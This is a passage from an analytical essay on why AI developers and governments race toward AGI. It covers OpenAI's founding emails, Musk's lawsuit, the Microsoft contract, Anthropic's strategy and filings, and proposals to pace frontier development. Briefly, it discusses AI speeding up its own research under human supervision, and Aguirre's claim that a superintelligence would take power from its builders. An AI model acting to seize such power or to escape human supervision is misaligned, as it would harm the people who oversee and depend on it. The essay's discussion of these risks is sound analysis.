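These calculations also leave out timing. Even if somebody would have built AGI eventually, a race could mean that it arrives in 2030 instead of, say, 2050, when Google might have built it without competition. People would then have twenty fewer years to prepare.

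### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Altman proposed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, but the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, govern the project and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator instead of a stake in what they built, to weaken the link between money and results.

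Musk had his own reasons to worry about Google. According to *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), by Cade Metz and colleagues at the *New York Times*, he argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page at a party in July 2015. Page described a future in which people merged with machines, different kinds of intelligence competed, and the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

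Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013. If the *Times* date is right, Altman proposed the project before the party, so the quarrel can explain Musk's support but not the original idea. One commenter on the email archive suspects that Musk would have found some other fault in whoever was leading. In the commenter's view, people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else.

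Still, the fear of Google seems to have been real, since Musk also expressed it in private. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Google already owned DeepMind by then.

OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 was gentler and did not name Google. Its founders wrote that it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In November, Greg Brockman had told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning". Musk replied that the planned $100 million was too little and that he wanted a figure of $1 billion, so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The public and private accounts are compatible, but only the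 private one shows which companies OpenAI wanted to beat.

They differ more on openness. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AGI came closer, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

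### Money and control

Competing with Google soon required funding on a similar scale, for reasons given in an email in the archive. Researchers can use computers to run many small experiments or to run one big experiment quickly, and the writer thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, a large cluster of computers could run more experiments but couldn't speed up a single large one, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Once large clusters could also speed up big experiments, a nonprofit funded by donations was at a serious disadvantage.

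In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI says Musk registered a company called Open Artificial Technologies on September 15 as its proposed successor. OpenAI also says he wanted a majority of the shares and full control, and walked away when he didn't get them.

Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiations had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you" (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they argued that it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

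In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. If two people who worked closely with Altman couldn't tell what was driving him, outsiders should be cautious about their own guesses.

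Musk called the email "the final straw" and told the two either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Later he tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, which he considered the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". He thought even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero. A tiny chance is enough to justify entering the race in the first case in the table, but not in a case where entering makes Google noticeably faster.

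Brockman also kept a diary, which may be the frankest of the papers. In November 2017 he acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to being a nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls this the most damaging evidence against the company. In an earlier entry, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Money was evidently part of what he wanted from OpenAI. But people also use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject, and he had joined in 2015, when OpenAI planned to keep researchers' pay separate from what they built.

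Each side quoted the documents that helped its case. Musk's lawyers relied on the diary, while OpenAI posted emails that showed Musk asking for a for-profit company. One reader of the archive found that the wording of "Honest Thoughts" differs slightly between the court's copy and the one on OpenAI's website. The difference hardly affects the meaning, but it is a good reason to prefer the court's copy.

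The trial took three weeks in the spring of 2026, and Altman, Brockman, Musk, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified. The underlying question was whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust that Altman and Brockman then violated, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It went unanswered because the nine advisory jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality", Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. Because the verdict concerned only timing, it isn't evidence about why anyone built OpenAI, but the case papers are.

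### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was meant to address a similar fear, that one large company would end up owning AGI. OpenAI told the public that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's license would cover only earlier technology. But OpenAI reportedly gave its investors a different test, a $100 billion profit threshold. This was roughly the amount its early investors could earn before their returns reached the agreed limit, so they would have been paid in full before Microsoft lost its rights.

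A board could sincerely have cared about both. Giving investors their promised return first might have been necessary to raise any money, and OpenAI thought it needed the money to compete with Google. But a safeguard against private ownership is late to protect the public if it takes effect only after the owners have made $100 billion.

The October 2025 agreement weakened the safeguard further. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. It also became free to pursue AGI on its own, which the earlier terms had prevented, and announced its superintelligence team within two weeks. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. By then Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had also become a competitor.

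### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". Like Altman in 2015, when there were fewer rivals, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier so that less careful ones don't have it to themselves.

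Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed that, but also thought people could choose not to build AGI, would need to expect extraordinary benefits before starting an AI company. Starting one is much easier to justify if they think someone will build AGI anyway.

Anthropic gave a second reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which is that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models. It also said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the product that made OpenAI famous. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's founders meant what they said, but it is also discouraging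 for any developer thinking of holding back alone.

Anthropic described the race differently when it was seeking money from investors. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023) quotes a pitch predicting that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". An investor who believed this would want to invest quickly. The pitch and the essay can both be sincere, since a company that wants to influence the frontier has to reach it. But the pitch would also have encouraged every rival that heard it to spend more.

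*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities might improve faster than it could develop and test the matching safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, but the passages that journalists have reported do not say this.

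The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* ("Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement is imminent"), quotes Anthropic as saying in its amended filing of November 2 that it increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research. The company had once failed to notice a large acceleration in time, and it thought it might soon reach the threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy. On November 10 it told investors that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

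However, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself, without effective human supervision, even if that became possible. So its stated plan is to let AI do more of the research while people stay in charge. Mowshowitz's reading goes further than the quoted passages, but it is a reasonable inference about where competition leads, since a developer whose rivals use AI to work twice as fast can't easily refuse to do the same.

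### Whether new entrants sped up the race

If the figures in the example are roughly right, founding OpenAI was justified only if Google had more than a 72% chance of building AGI without it. DeepMind was already pursuing AGI with plenty of Google's money, and would presumably have kept trying. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. With that design available and computing getting cheaper, someone would probably have trained a very large language model sooner or later.

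Google declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT came out. In February 2023, after Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge about Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." That April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories to move faster.

OpenAI also gave rise to two new rivals, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Another commenter on the email archive blames Musk's support for OpenAI for intensifying the race, and says DeepMind previously had no real competition. That claim is slightly exaggerated, since Google and Facebook both had large AI laboratories in 2015, but few people outside DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI.

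The record therefore looks more like the bad case, at least on timing. OpenAI made its main rival hurry, which is what its founders should have feared most. It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI also made AGI more likely in the long run, because nobody can know how AI would have developed since 2015 without it.

Later entrants had a better argument that someone would build AGI anyway, because each developer that acted on that belief made it more accurate for the next one. By 2021 Google and OpenAI were both working on AGI, so one more company made less difference to the odds that it would be built, and by 2023 xAI could point to three established competitors.

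### Governments that fear falling behind

Governments reason similarly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to race for AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

AI companies encourage this fear and share it. In a statement on Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", although this had little bearing on whether the company had broken a promise to a donor. Anthropic warned investors that authoritarian governments could use AI to create surveillance states, and said it would work with free societies to prevent this. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation.

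As with companies, the argument depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was racing for AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was racing for it, but that didn't show that the government was. Politicians have overestimated rivals before. In the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was well ahead.

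Many of the scientists on the original Manhattan Project joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, some because of the war with Japan and some because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Fear of a rival can start a project that people then continue for other reasons, so today's AI developers might not stop even if every competitor did.

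### Would they accept a slowdown that bound everyone?

A developer driven only by its rivals should welcome a slowdown that applies to every developer. In the first case in the table, suppose a slowdown gave researchers enough time to halve the harm from the rival's AGI, to −50. The expected result of the race would improve from −72 to −36. If the developer stopped alone, it would lose its chance of building AGI first, and the expected result would worsen to −90. A developer can therefore race today and still consistently ask the government to slow everyone down.

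On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and for the government to have the power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept the outside evaluators on its own, but considers the other measures useful only if the whole industry takes part. This position is what the example predicts, and it is also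 convenient for Anthropic. However, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company can hold back at least one model by itself.

Leaders risk little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, and some of these leaders have poor records of acting on what they ask for. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In May, Altman recommended to the US Senate that powerful AI be licensed. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law.

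The leaders have also funded different sides of the debate over AI regulation. Brockman was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards. The donation was tiny for Anthropic, but it went toward something the company says it wants, and it annoyed people in government whose goodwill the company needed.

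Rivalry alone doesn't easily explain why Amodei opposes a general pause. If he worried only that someone less careful might win, a long pause that reliably bound everyone should appeal to him more than a 90-day wait. He may doubt that anyone could enforce such a pause in China. He may also want the medical benefits he has written about, or the revenue to pay Anthropic's computing bills. A mixture of motives explains his position better than any one of them.

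Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". He means that an industry can shape regulation to protect itself. Suppose the assessments cost each developer $200 million a year. That would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual sales, which are running at about $68 billion, but it would force a start-up that had raised $100 million to close.

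The reply to Sacks is that Amodei's rules are for frontier laboratories, and a start-up with $100 million can't train a frontier model. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because a competitor two months behind could use the wait to catch up. A company that wanted only protection from competitors probably wouldn't invite the government to block its own training runs. But if the law also covered cheaper models that start-ups adapt for particular industries, it would protect Anthropic from the competitors most likely to undercut it. Sacks's charge is plausible for some versions of the law, and nobody can settle it until Congress writes one.

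In *The real AI fight* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up both mistakenly believe that today's programs will grow into superhuman ones. If he is right, every warning from an AI company also serves as advertising. But the belief he criticized looks far less foolish now than it did in 2023.

### Accounts that put power or ideology first

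Aguirre thinks companies and governments want AGI for the power it would bring. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that they are mistaken to expect that power, because a superintelligence would absorb it instead of giving it to its builders. He relies mainly on reasoning about incentives and control. Documents from OpenAI's founders offer more direct evidence of a desire for power. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, Altman's first plan gave five people the final say over AGI, and both men wanted to be chief executive.

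Anthropic's founders have also arranged to keep control. When the company goes public, they will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general votes, according to the cover of its S-1. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders' special share pays them nothing, so its only value is control. They may want that control because they enjoy power, or because they want to stop shareholders from forcing them to put profit ahead of safety. Fear of a rival and desire for power are very hard to separate here, because people who want to keep AGI out of the wrong hands have to decide who should control it, and they tend to choose themselves.

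Yoshua Bengio argues that people believe what lets them continue their work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he describes how hard it was for him and colleagues to accept that work they had thought beneficial might be dangerous. His evidence is personal experience, which can show that this happens but not how often.

The founders' conclusions are suspiciously self-serving. Altman argued for a project he would help govern, Musk for his own control and then for Tesla, and Anthropic's founders for starting Anthropic. None of them decided to make Google's AGI safer by working at Google, although for some of them that might have been the best way. One commenter on the email archive notes the self-serving pattern in Musk and Altman, while another thinks both probably believe they are doing what is best for humanity. Both commenters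 could be right, because people can sincerely believe conclusions they reached through motivated reasoning.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI stems from ideology. They connect it to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and to several related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence comes from the members' writings, the movements' funding and the overlap in membership.

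Ideology helps explain why a few people set out to build AGI before there was much reason to think they could, which scaling results and sales don't explain. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI. Page's talk of merging with machines is plainly transhumanist. The ideology's link to eugenics explains much less, because people can adopt an idea without sharing its founders' reasons for holding it.

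We also can't predict from someone's membership in these movements whether they will build AGI or try to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute helped organize the Singularity Summit, first wanted to create superhuman AI and later became its best-known opponent. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai".
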